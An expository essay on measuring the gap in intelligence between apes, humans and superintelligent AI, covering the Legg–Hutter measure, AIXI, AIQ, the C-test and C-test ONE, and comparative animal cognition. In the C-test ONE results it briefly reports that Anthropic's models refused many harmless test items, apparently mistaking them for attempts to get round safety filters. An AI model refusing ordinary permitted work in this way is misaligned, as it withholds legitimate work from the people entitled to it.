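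Changing the universal machine that sets the weight of each environment can make AIXI score close to 0 on the Legg–Hutter measure. The new machine puts almost all the weight on one environment, which gives no reward forever if the agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. An agent that starts with a different action therefore scores close to 1. AIXI doesn't change its first action because it still uses the original machine's weights to choose what to do.

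The weights can also make almost any agent look highly intelligent. For any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, half the weight can go to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. With suitable weights on the other environments, the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI with these weights built in also follows the policy, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never tests whether deviating would really end the rewards, it can score close to the minimum when someone else scores it using a different machine's weights.

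The constant is harmless for prediction because a predictor keeps receiving data whatever it predicts, and so recovers from a bad starting point. It can harm an agent, which may avoid the actions that would show it was wrong. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of starting weights can prevent this.

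The same construction can produce almost any gap ratio. Suppose an ape, a human and a superintelligence each have a fixed first action, and all three actions differ. An environment can use that action to give them rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively, on every later turn. With 99.9% of the weight on this environment, the gap ratio is about 1. Lowering the human's reward to 0.1 makes it about 9.

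In the toy case, the agents keep their order under any weights, because the superintelligence never earns less than the human, and the human never earns less than the ape. Leike and Hutter prove that when all computable environments count, the choice of weights can change the order of any two agents that behave differently. Some environment leads both agents to the point where they first diverge and then rewards only one of them. If an environment that rewarded only the ape in this way had enough weight, the ape could outscore the superintelligence.

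The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter think a natural reference machine would exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". The physicist Markus Müller tried to find one by supposing that machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and asking which machines come up most often in the long run. The process never settles into stable frequencies. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but then someone has to choose the ordinary machine. This requirement can also still admit contrived machines. A machine that punishes agents for departing from a favoured policy, as long as that policy has an expected reward above 0.001, needs a translator of only 10 bits to imitate the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the translator's length depends partly on how long it takes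 to describe the favoured policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that a class of machines suitable for induction must not allow arbitrary weights.

### AIQ, a computable approximation

One can still choose a simple machine, run the test and see whether the results look sensible. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, with a test they named the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random. A program of n bits has probability 2^(−n) of being generated, so short programs get more weight because they appear more often. The agent's AIQ is its unweighted average reward over the sample. Every program that produces a given environment adds to that environment's weight, though the shortest adds the most.

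Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight one-character commands. They add a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. On each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. They discard programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, since nobody can tell in general whether a slow program will ever finish. They also run each program a second time with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random averages zero.

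They compared six agents:

- Random chooses actions at random.
- Freq learns the average reward of each action but ignores what it observes.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard learning algorithms that estimate the long-term value of an action in each situation.
- HLQ(λ) is a variant that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) developed, approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of the environment and simulating a sample of possible futures.

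Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs per test, except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. In trials of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in the order of the list, as Legg and Veness had expected. Shorter trials lowered the scores, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More simulation of the future consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. Varying the number of symbols on the machine's tape between 2 and 20 did not qualitatively change the results.

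Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. The scores of the four simpler learners matched the original results well, but MC-AIXI's did not. He also found, contrary to the original results, that changing the number of available actions had some effect. He judged the test reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings.

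These results answer part of Leike and Hutter's objection. Legg and Veness got a plausible ranking of learning algorithms from a simple machine they chose for convenience, the first and only one they tried. However, the gap ratio depends on the spacing as well as the order, and results that are "qualitatively the same" can still differ in spacing. The order also depended on how long the agents had to learn. A real comparison would have to allow for this, since an ape or a human would not sit through 100,000 turns.

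The experiment also included no apes or humans. Legg and Veness describe a related test, by other researchers, in which people interacted with small artificial worlds and did no better than a simple Q-learning algorithm. They suspect this was because the worlds had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Worlds built from random programs may not be any easier for humans. Almost 40% of the BF programs were no more than 10 symbols long, and those under 5 symbols produced nothing very interesting. Once programs reached 30 symbols, Legg and Veness themselves could not understand many of the environments. An ape, whose brain is suited to finding fruit and dealing with other apes, might score close to Random, and a human might not score much higher.

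### Whether simple environments should count for more

With a different reference machine, the test would measure different skills. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments made of lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They also consider a much more complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that each kind of problem would come up about as often as it does in life. They used a simple machine because a realistic one would be far harder to build.

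The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the preference for simplicity itself. They welcome a definition of intelligence in terms of decisions across many environments, but know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They argue that simple and complex things exist together in nature, since particles make up galaxies and molecules make up mammals. They also find the word "simplicity" vague and think people interpret it in very different ways. Manski had earlier criticised scientists who use Occam's razor to choose a single hypothesis when they could report what follows from each plausible one.

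Υ keeps every computable environment and only gives them different weights, so the complaint about choosing a single hypothesis doesn't apply to it. K is precise once someone has chosen a reference machine, although people who disagree about what is simple could express that disagreement by choosing different machines.

The claim that simple environments are no more likely than complex ones is harder to answer. One defence is that some unequal weighting is unavoidable. The "no free lunch" theorems show, roughly, that all methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems, so with even weights all agents would tie and there would be no gaps to compare. And if the weights of infinitely many environments add up to a finite total, they must eventually become tiny, so extremely complex environments can't individually count for much. But this argument doesn't determine how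 quickly the weights should fall. Halving the weight for each extra bit is natural if one thinks of programs as coin tosses, but other rates would also give a finite total and would change the gap ratio.

Legg and Hutter's better argument is that favouring simple explanations is part of acting intelligently. They imagine a man who points to ten-dollar notes one by one, handing over each note if the player says "yes" and keeping it if the player says "no". After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says "yes" every time. If the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" in round 13, a player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by luck. A good test should reward the sensible player on average, which is possible only if simple patterns continue more often than they break.

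Dominitz and Manski cite an argument by Tom Sterkenburg that also supports a preference for simplicity in learning, without assuming that the truth is simple. Preferring a limited set of simple hypotheses helps a learner avoid fitting accidents in its data. But that doesn't give a tester a reason to weight simple environments more heavily. To compare a superintelligence with humans in the actual world, the tester needs weights that reflect which problems arise there and how much they matter. Designing a vaccine has a long description, so it would count for almost nothing in Υ on a simple reference machine. Building weights for real-world problems into the reference machine would make the scale more relevant to the comparison with apes, but would also make it depend on human judgment.

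### What a ceiling does to distances

Even a perfect reference machine would leave a problem at the top of the scale. Every score is at most AIXI's, so the gap ratio for any machine is at most

(AIXI's score − human score) / (human score − ape score)

If an ape scored 0.3, a human 0.7 and AIXI 0.95, no machine could have a gap ratio above 0.63. A superintelligence in Chalmers's sense, with an ape in place of his mouse, would be impossible on that scale, because humans would be more than halfway from the ape to AIXI. If the human scored 0.4 instead, the limit would be 5.5. So the largest possible gap ratio depends on how far below AIXI humans and apes score, which nobody knows.

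Scores also bunch together near the top. As a simplified example, suppose that environments of complexity n have a combined weight of 2^(−n), and that each agent gets full reward up to some complexity limit and none beyond it. If the limit is 5 bits for the ape, 10 for the human and 20 for the superintelligence, they score about 0.969, 0.999 and 0.999999. The gap between the human and the superintelligence is then about 0.03 times the gap between the ape and the human. Measured by the limits themselves, the gaps are 10 bits and 5 bits, a ratio of 2.

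If intelligence is defined as expected reward, the small gap is real, because an agent that already collects 99.9% of the available reward has little left to gain. But a superintelligence able to handle every environment up to 20 bits could do a great deal that no human can, and this would barely raise its Υ. François Chollet's later definition is based on how efficiently a system learns, not on its total reward. Comparing agents by their complexity limits would avoid the bunching, but it requires environments that get harder as they get more complex, which K alone doesn't ensure.

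## Setting difficulty without a reference population

Comparing agents by the hardest tasks they can handle requires arranging tasks by difficulty. Researchers usually estimate difficulty from how often a sample of people succeeds, but this method fails where the gap ratio most depends on it. If nobody in the sample solves an item, the results don't show how much harder it is than the rest, and the order of difficulty might be different for chimpanzees. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and several co-authors have tried for almost thirty years to calculate difficulty from the task itself.

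### One test for any subject

Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda proposed a discipline called universal psychometrics in *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (2012) and developed it in *Universal psychometrics* (2014). The discipline's subjects form the "machine kingdom", which includes any individual or group, whether artificial, biological or a mixture of the two, such as a chimpanzee, a language model, a person with a notebook or a swarm of robots.

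Giving animals, humans and machines the same IQ test would not work. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, mention a small program from 2003 that scored fairly well on many IQ tests without being intelligent. They want the tester to start with a mathematical definition of an ability, derive tasks and their difficulties from it, and only then look for a way to present the tasks to a particular subject.

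No fixed set of tasks would suit every member of the machine kingdom, so the test has to adapt. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test, which a tester can stop at any moment and which becomes more accurate the longer it runs. It starts with very simple environments and very fast interaction. When the subject does well, the environments become more complex, and when the subject does badly, the interaction slows down. The score reflects the complexity and speed the subject reached. Unlike expected reward on the Legg–Hutter measure, such scores don't bunch up near a maximum.

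When a subject fails, the tester can't tell whether the task was too hard or the presentation was wrong for that subject. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's procedure therefore records every result and uses the record to choose the next combination of task, speed and level of detail. The subject's score is the best it achieves under any presentation. In practice, every score is a lower limit, because the tester can never be sure of having found the best presentation.

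### Levin complexity as a limit on search

All of this requires a way to calculate difficulty. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program, and a short program can take an enormous time to run. Levin complexity, written Kt, counts both. For an object x, it is the smallest value of

length of p in bits + log₂(number of steps p takes)

among all programs p that produce x.

The formula comes from a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the rule behind a series. The method runs every possible program side by side and gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time. If it needs 1,024 steps, it finishes after about a million steps of the whole search, and the log₂ of that is about 20,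 or 10 + log₂ 1,024. A 14-bit program that needs only 16 steps finishes after about 262,000 steps, and the log₂ of that is about 18, or 14 + log₂ 16. The search finds the 14-bit program first, although it is longer. Kt is therefore the logarithm of the time this blind search needs at most, and each extra bit of Kt doubles that time.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once the search has found a program with a total of 18, only a limited number of programs could have a lower total, and each can run for only a limited number of steps before its total reaches 18.

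However, Kt is an upper limit on difficulty, and solvers differ in how far below it they can get. Anyone who has been to school recognises the odd numbers without searching through programs. A series made with a cryptographic hash function is at the other extreme, because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the terms look random. The rule takes one line to write and runs quickly, so Kt is low, but the terms give a solver no clue, and blind search may be the only option. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, regards this as the serious case of an item that looks easy but that everyone fails. Nobody has proved that there are functions for which working backwards is always infeasible.

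### The C-test and its unquestionable series

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used these ideas to build the C-test. Its items are letter series like those in IQ tests, but each comes from a program written in a very small programming language. Enumerating programs from the shortest upwards gives the difficulty of each series without trying it on anyone. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reproduce examples with Kt values of 9, 12 and 14.

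Series suit this approach because the program that generates a series is also its solution. In the Legg–Hutter measure, by contrast, a complex environment may be easy.

A contrived rule can justify any wrong answer to a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8, so the C-test uses only "unquestionable" series, in which no program of similar length produces the same opening and then continues differently. The series a, b, c, a qualifies because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c doesn't qualify because two about equally simple rules fit it and continue it differently. "The nth letter n times" predicts another c, while "one a, then each later letter twice" predicts d. Showing more letters would rule out one of them.

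### People against a simple learning program

The first attempt to give humans and an AI program the same universal test was disappointing. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, Insa Cabrera (2011) tested some people and Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that Legg and Veness also used. The exercises came from a class of small artificial worlds that the project had designed to be as general as possible. The people and the program did the same exercises through different interfaces. The raw version of an exercise is a string of characters, and the version for people shows the same information in pictures.

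The people did not clearly outscore the Q-learning program. Insa Cabrera had set out to check whether the difference in scores would match the difference actually expected between the two. Since Q-learning can do very little outside such exercises, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype might well be universal but did not measure intelligence properly. They list possible reasons: the prototype did not adapt to the subject, its patterns were simple, it had no noise, its range of worlds was narrow, and nothing in it required social behaviour. Another possible reason is that randomly generated patterns suit algorithms better than people, as Legg and Veness suspect.

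It makes sense to reject a test that fails an easy case like this, just as one would reject a thermometer that gave the same reading in ice and boiling water. But this kind of check covers only the order of the subjects, because nobody has a comparable expectation about how far above humans a superintelligence should be. It also carries some risk of circularity, since a designer who keeps revising a test until humans outscore machines has used the gap between them to build the scale that was supposed to measure it.

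### C-test ONE: a language model as the reference machine

The original C-test used a minimal computer with no knowledge of the world. Such a computer needs a long program to print the kings and queens of England, because without that knowledge the names are an almost random list, whereas a short description is enough for most people in Britain. Hernández-Orallo's 2026 paper introduces C-test ONE, which replaces the minimal computer with a language model. A program is an instruction or hint in ordinary language, such as "the weekdays backwards", and the model runs it by writing out the answer.

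The test measures the length of a hint in bits, according to how low a probability the model gives it after reading the visible part of the series. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long. Difficulty is the length of the shortest hint that makes the model continue the series correctly, plus log₂ of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates along the way. If the model needs no hint, difficulty is just log₂ of the number of tokens.

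One item combines three lists: Michelin star levels, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". To meet the unquestionable requirement, any rival rule must take at least 20.6 bits more to state than the full rule. That is the length of the shortest exception that could be added to the rule, such as "except at term 6". With only five terms shown, the item fails, because the full rule takes 131.5 bits and "repeat these five terms" takes 138.9. With 13 terms shown, the shortest rival takes 165 bits and the item passes.

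Those 13 terms include only four tastes. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrongly went back to "sweet" both without a hint and with the hint "basic tastes". With the hint "5 basic tastes", it added umami and continued correctly. That hint contributes 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, needed a longer hint, and the item's difficulty for it was 74.9 bits. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning could not continue the series with any of the hints it received.

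An item can be much too hard for the model that sets its difficulty, because the process starts from the answer. A separate model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule and writes out the series, which is much easier than working out the rule from the series. It then runs the rule several times to check that it gives the same terms each time. Of 151 items, 107 passed this check. Qwen3-14B made 71 of those unquestionable and certified 51, meaning it could continue those 51 series when given some description of the rule. Phi-4 certified 38 and Qwen3-8B 32.

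Hernández-Orallo's method doesn't need a sample of test-takers, but people still influence it because they wrote the text that the language model learned from. He acknowledges that the items lean towards English and Western culture. A hint adds less to an item's difficulty when it names something people often write about, so difficulty in C-test ONE depends on whose writing the model is trained on.

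### Results from twelve models

Twelve language models took the test. Each saw the opening of a series and had to give the next five terms, all correct, in each of three attempts. Across the 51 items, difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). Hernández-Orallo then fitted a success curve for each model and defined the model's ability as the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50%. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.76.

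These are good results for difficulties calculated without any test-takers, but they don't show that Levin complexity in particular is responsible. The number of characters in the least complex statement of the rule correlated −0.70 with success, though such simple counts did worse with the other two reference machines. Levin complexity without its running-time term gave −0.78. The largest token budget could add only 13.6 bits, so on these items Kt is nearly the same as the size of the hint in bits. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term because the theory requires it and he expects it to matter more in longer tasks.

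Some items also fit a simpler rule than the intended one. One used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but it showed only Fibonacci numbers below 10, so it looked like the ordinary sequence. Three of the 51 items had this fault, and removing them strengthens the correlation to −0.84. Anthropic's models also refused many items, perhaps because their safety filters mistook the strange series for attempts to get round them. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass a refused request to another model, so roughly two-fifths of the answers counted for Claude Fable 5.1 came from a substitute, and its refusals don't measure its ability to solve the items.

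The hardest item has a difficulty of 380 bits. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the twelve, falls below one-third at 190 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits the "supraintelligence window", where the test could still tell stronger models apart. A scale needs such a window to measure systems beyond today's best, but this one contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of its attempts at them and solved two of the ten in most attempts, so its real success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

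The difficulty numbers for those two items are probably too high. Qwen3-14B couldn't recall some lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, so the description had to spell them out, which added many bits. The six strongest models solved both items in most attempts. The other eight items were hard for everyone, and six of them required five or more operations. But only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten, so the top of the scale depends on a single reference machine.

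No human or animal has taken C-test ONE. People could take it, although many would fail an item that a model with a good memory for lists can solve without a hint. Apes and other animals can't read the items, so they would score about zero. The gap between humans and apes would then equal the human's score, as would the gap between humans and mice.

### Testing the claim to a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo claims that C-test ONE measures ability on a ratio scale. Bits have a true zero and can be added, and each additional bit doubles the search. He contrasts this with ordinary psychometrics, where one can stretch the ability scale and reshape the success curves to match.

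He also tests empirically whether the scale has a true zero. If it does, changing the reference machine should change only the unit, so the twelve models' abilities measured with one machine should be proportional to their abilities measured with another. They are very nearly proportional. The correlations between machines are at least 0.985, and lines fitted to the pairs of abilities pass within 7 bits of the origin, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. Two very weak models, which score close to zero on every machine, raise the correlations, but without them the correlations are still 0.94 to 0.98.

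A stricter check is whether the ratio of two gaps is the same on all three machines, since changing the unit can't affect that ratio. Of the twelve models, the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B can stand in for the ape, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for the human and GPT-5.6 Sol for the superintelligence. Hernández-Orallo reports where each fitted curve crosses two-thirds and one-third success. On a logistic curve, the 50% point lies halfway between them. The abilities and gaps below, in bits, are calculated from his published crossings and do not appear in his paper.

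| Reference machine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower gap | Upper gap | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.5 | 87 | 159.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 0.94 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 78 | 151.5 | 70 | 73.5 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 120.5 | 238.5 | 93.5 | 118 | 1.26 |

Which gap is larger depends on the machine. The difference between 0.94 and 1.05 may be only measurement error, because raising Haiku's ability on Phi-4 by about 4 bits would remove it, and changing one technical setting of the fit moves some abilities by as much as 6 bits. Bringing the Qwen3-8B figure down to 0.94 would take about 16 bits. The Qwen3-8B figure is also extrapolated, since the hardest item that Qwen3-8B certified has a difficulty of 190 bits, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's supposed ability of 238.5. So the results don't refute the claim to a ratio scale, but they show that a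 correlation of 0.985 between machines can leave open whether a gap ratio is above or below 1.

The choice of 50% as the success rate that defines ability also matters. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, GPT-5.6 Sol's success falls from two-thirds to one-third over 61 bits, Haiku's over 36 and Qwen2.5-1.5B's over 3. Because the curves differ so much in steepness, the distance between two models depends on the success rate at which it is measured. With Phi-4 as the reference machine, the ratio of the gaps is about 1.27 at two-thirds success and 0.92 at one-third, so the choice of success rate determines which gap is larger. Bits can still measure the difficulty of items, which the reference machine fixes in advance, but turning item difficulties into a single ability for each model requires a convention.

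Measuring difficulty in bits, the logarithm of the number of search steps, is also a choice. One could use the number of steps itself, which also has a true zero. With Qwen3-14B, the upper gap is slightly smaller than the lower one in bits, but it would be about 7 billion trillion times as large in steps. Hernández-Orallo prefers bits because a steady rise in bits corresponds to exponential growth in search. He suggests comparing the abilities with the computing power used to train and run the models. If each doubling of computing power added about the same number of bits at every level, that would be a reason to treat each bit as the same increase in ability. Otherwise, each bit represents only a doubling of the steps in Levin's search, which none of the examinees uses.

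The zero means less than the word "ratio" suggests. A difficulty near zero means that the reference machine continues the series without help, as Qwen3-14B did with 15 of its 51 items. A subject that can barely manage those items has little of what the test measures, but does not necessarily have little intelligence. The choice of reference machine also affects individual scores somewhat. On 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 certified, each machine's own difficulties predicted its successes better than the other machine's did, though the difference was small for Phi-4. Hernández-Orallo therefore excludes reference machines from the examinees. For the twelve examinees, it made almost no difference which of the two machines set the difficulties.

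### SuperARC and measures of prediction

SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, is a rival test that also uses series of increasing algorithmic complexity. According to Hernández-Orallo, who is not a neutral judge, it has a fixed list of mostly binary series and no rule against ambiguous ones, so a reasonable continuation may be marked wrong. He says its main finding is that language models asked for the pattern behind a series mostly return something equivalent to "print the series".

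SuperARC excludes shared cultural knowledge as contamination, while C-test ONE counts it as part of ability. Excluding it is appealing for a comparison that includes apes, because an ape knows nothing about weekdays or Michelin stars. But strings of 0s and 1s are not neutral either. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that testing humans on bit sequences is like testing animals or machines in settings built for humans. The material in the 2011 trial may have been abstract enough to cancel the humans' advantages.

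David Gamez's *P: A Universal Measure of Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also aims at a ratio scale, but measures intelligence through prediction. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Gamez treats an AI system's ability to predict as equivalent to its ability to achieve goals. That paper accepts the equivalence for a system whose only goal is to make predictions, such as a weather forecasting program. It calls the equivalence doubtful for a system that has many goals or sets new ones for itself, because the variety of goals then matters as well as predictive accuracy.

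A measure of prediction can easily have a true zero, since an agent may get nothing right. But as with puzzles solved per hour, a ratio scale for the count is not yet a ratio scale for ability. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves an agent's errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them, so the relative size of the two gains depends on whether one counts successes or compares error rates.

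## Giving animals, humans and machines a fair test

A subject may fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability, even when the tester knows exactly how difficult the task is. In 1981, pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal collects food from the ends of several arms and wastes time by returning to one it has already emptied. The experimenters suspected that pigeons have a poor memory for places. Four years later, another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the earlier rats. The psychologist Macphail (1987), who describes both experiments in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, had guessed before the second one that the set-up caused the pigeons' poor performance.

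The shape of a maze is a contextual variable, a feature of the test situation that changes performance without changing ability. Others are how hungry the animal is, how well it can see the signal, and whether it has hands or wings to respond with. For a machine, contextual variables include the prompt and the surrounding software.

### Bitterman's systematic variation

M. E. Bitterman, an American psychologist who compared learning in fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, used the term "contextual variables" in the 1960s. He knew that testers can't make these variables equal for two species. It makes no sense, for example, to ask whether a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat. His remedy was systematic variation. Suppose goldfish fail a problem that rats solve for food. The experimenter repeats the problem with fish that have gone without food for different lengths of time. If the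 fish fail at every level of hunger and the rats succeed across a wide range of levels, hunger doesn't explain the difference. The experimenter then varies the size of the reward, the signals and the required movement in the same way, until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation.

One of Bitterman's own comparisons shows how long this can take. Rats that have been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slow down when the reward drops to 16, and become slower than rats that have only ever had 16. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms did not slow down when the reward dropped to 4. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, and fish don't. He later found that goldfish do learn to associate one stimulus with another, which was what he had meant by an expectation. Macphail points out that rats don't always show the effect either.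 When a strong sugar solution is replaced with a weak one, they don't slow down in the alley, although the effect appears in their drinking.

The main weakness of the method is that the contextual variables are endless. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* concedes that testers may never be able to ensure that every one of them suits the species. Systematic variation can therefore show that a difference in ability is much more likely, but it can't prove one. Researchers also have to rerun the whole experiment for each new variable they suspect, so few have used the method.

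### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates in 1982 and found no difference between any two non-human species that he could confidently attribute to intellect. In 1987 he argued that psychologists should accept the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intellect, in either kind or degree. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to an inborn device for learning language.

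If he was right, goldfish, mice and chimpanzees all belong at one point on the scale, and humans at another. The gap between humans and apes would then equal the gap between humans and mice, so Chalmers would have got the same gap ratio by measuring from an ape instead of a mouse.

One objection to the hypothesis is that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. In a commentary published with Macphail's article, the physiologist H. B. Barlow wrote that without an agreed quantitative scale of intelligence, nobody can justifiably say that differences in amount exist or that they don't. The objection in Bitterman's commentary is stronger because it is based on evidence. Goldfish had failed to show the disappointment effect with several types of reward and response. Toads and painted turtles gave similar results, while rats, monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial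 showed the effect. This division follows the evolutionary tree, as if the mechanism had evolved in a reptile ancestral to birds and mammals. Unsuitable rewards and awkward apparatus would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern. However, Bitterman admits that goldfish may lack something other than a learning mechanism.

Macphail would accept a difference in intelligence between species only after a series of failures under varied conditions. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, calls this requirement unfair because journals rarely publish failures. In one of his own experiments, rats had to choose the odd one out of a set of objects, in 300 problems of five trials each. They did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, when they could remember which object had just brought a reward, but never on the first,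 when only the idea of oddness could help. The rats could evidently perceive the objects and make the response, and they evidently wanted the food, so contextual variables don't explain their failure. A journal rejected the paper, and its editor and one reviewer mentioned the negative result.

Researchers still disagree about whether vertebrate species differ in intelligence. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that primates solve a sorting task faster when attending to a single feature helps, while pigeons don't. In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, Colombo and Scarf (2020) agree with Macphail that vertebrates don't differ in kind, but think they differ in degree. They think the main difference is how far a tester has to allow for context. An animal that can solve a problem in almost any apparatus does seem to have something that an animal needing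 a specially built one lacks. If so, a tester who keeps adjusting the test until every subject passes is removing part of what the scale should measure.

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The best-known attempt to give apes and humans the same broad test is the Primate Cognition Test Battery. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave its 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. None of the subjects had seen the tasks before, and each took three to five hours over several days. In most tasks, a human experimenter sat behind a table and the subject chose between hiding places through a window or a mesh panel.

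The tasks cover a physical domain (space, quantities and causes) and a social domain (learning from others, communication, and understanding what others see and intend). The table shows the average share of correct responses, including for some individual tasks.

| Domain or task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical domain | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward as its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
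| Inferring from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social domain | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, rather than more intelligence of every kind. If the children had simply been more intelligent, they should have beaten the chimpanzees in both domains. Other researchers later used factor analysis to test whether results like these reflect a single ability.

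These scores can't provide the denominator of the gap ratio. In the physical domain, the gap between children and chimpanzees is zero, so any machine that beat the children would have an infinite gap ratio. The children were also only two years old. Adults would presumably pass almost all the physical tasks, so the battery couldn't measure how far above chimpanzees adults are.

The gap of 38 percentage points between children and chimpanzees in the social domain depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration. This task has only three trials, but it makes up one of the three equally weighted scales in the domain score and accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Without it, the children would score about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%. Guessing also distorts the comparison between domains, because a subject could succeed by chance in 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of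 the social ones.

### Whether the apes had a fair chance

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to how researchers have compared the social intelligence of apes and children. They liken these comparisons to past IQ testing, in which psychologists compared human groups that had been prepared very differently for the tests and attributed the results to inborn differences. In the ape studies, the humans are Western Europeans from industrial societies, and the apes are captives raised without European styles of social interaction. The two groups differ in species, upbringing and testing situation, so a difference in scores could come from any of these. In Herrmann's study, for instance, each child had a parent present and was tested by a member of their own species.

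Herrmann and her colleagues had anticipated some of this. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the other participant was a human or a member of the subject's own species. They also measured how readily each subject approached unfamiliar people and things. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness didn't predict anyone's social scores. The same chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tasks, with the same experimenter, so general fear or lack of interest is a poor explanation of their low social scores. But the physical tasks can't rule out the explanation that Leavens and his co-authors propose, because a lack of practice with European social habits would lower only the social scores.

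The most direct reply about upbringing came earlier, in answer to a different critic. Boesch (2007), in *What makes us human (Homo sapiens)?*, complained that experimental psychologists mostly treat the effects of environment and social conditions as minimal. Tomasello and Call, who had both worked on the battery, replied in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* that experiments control for most of the differences in testing. They added that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. This counters the charge that captivity had held the apes back. It also supports the later critics, because if being raised by humans improves an ape's skills, some of the difference between apes and children may come from their upbringing.

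Comparing apes of the same species that were raised differently can show how much of the human–ape gap disappears with a different upbringing. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recommends studying the effects of particular environments in this way, instead of declaring a whole type of research setting valid or invalid. It also warns against treating the results of deprived or traumatised apes as an upper limit on what apes can do. Using those results would overstate the human–ape gap and make the gap ratio too small.

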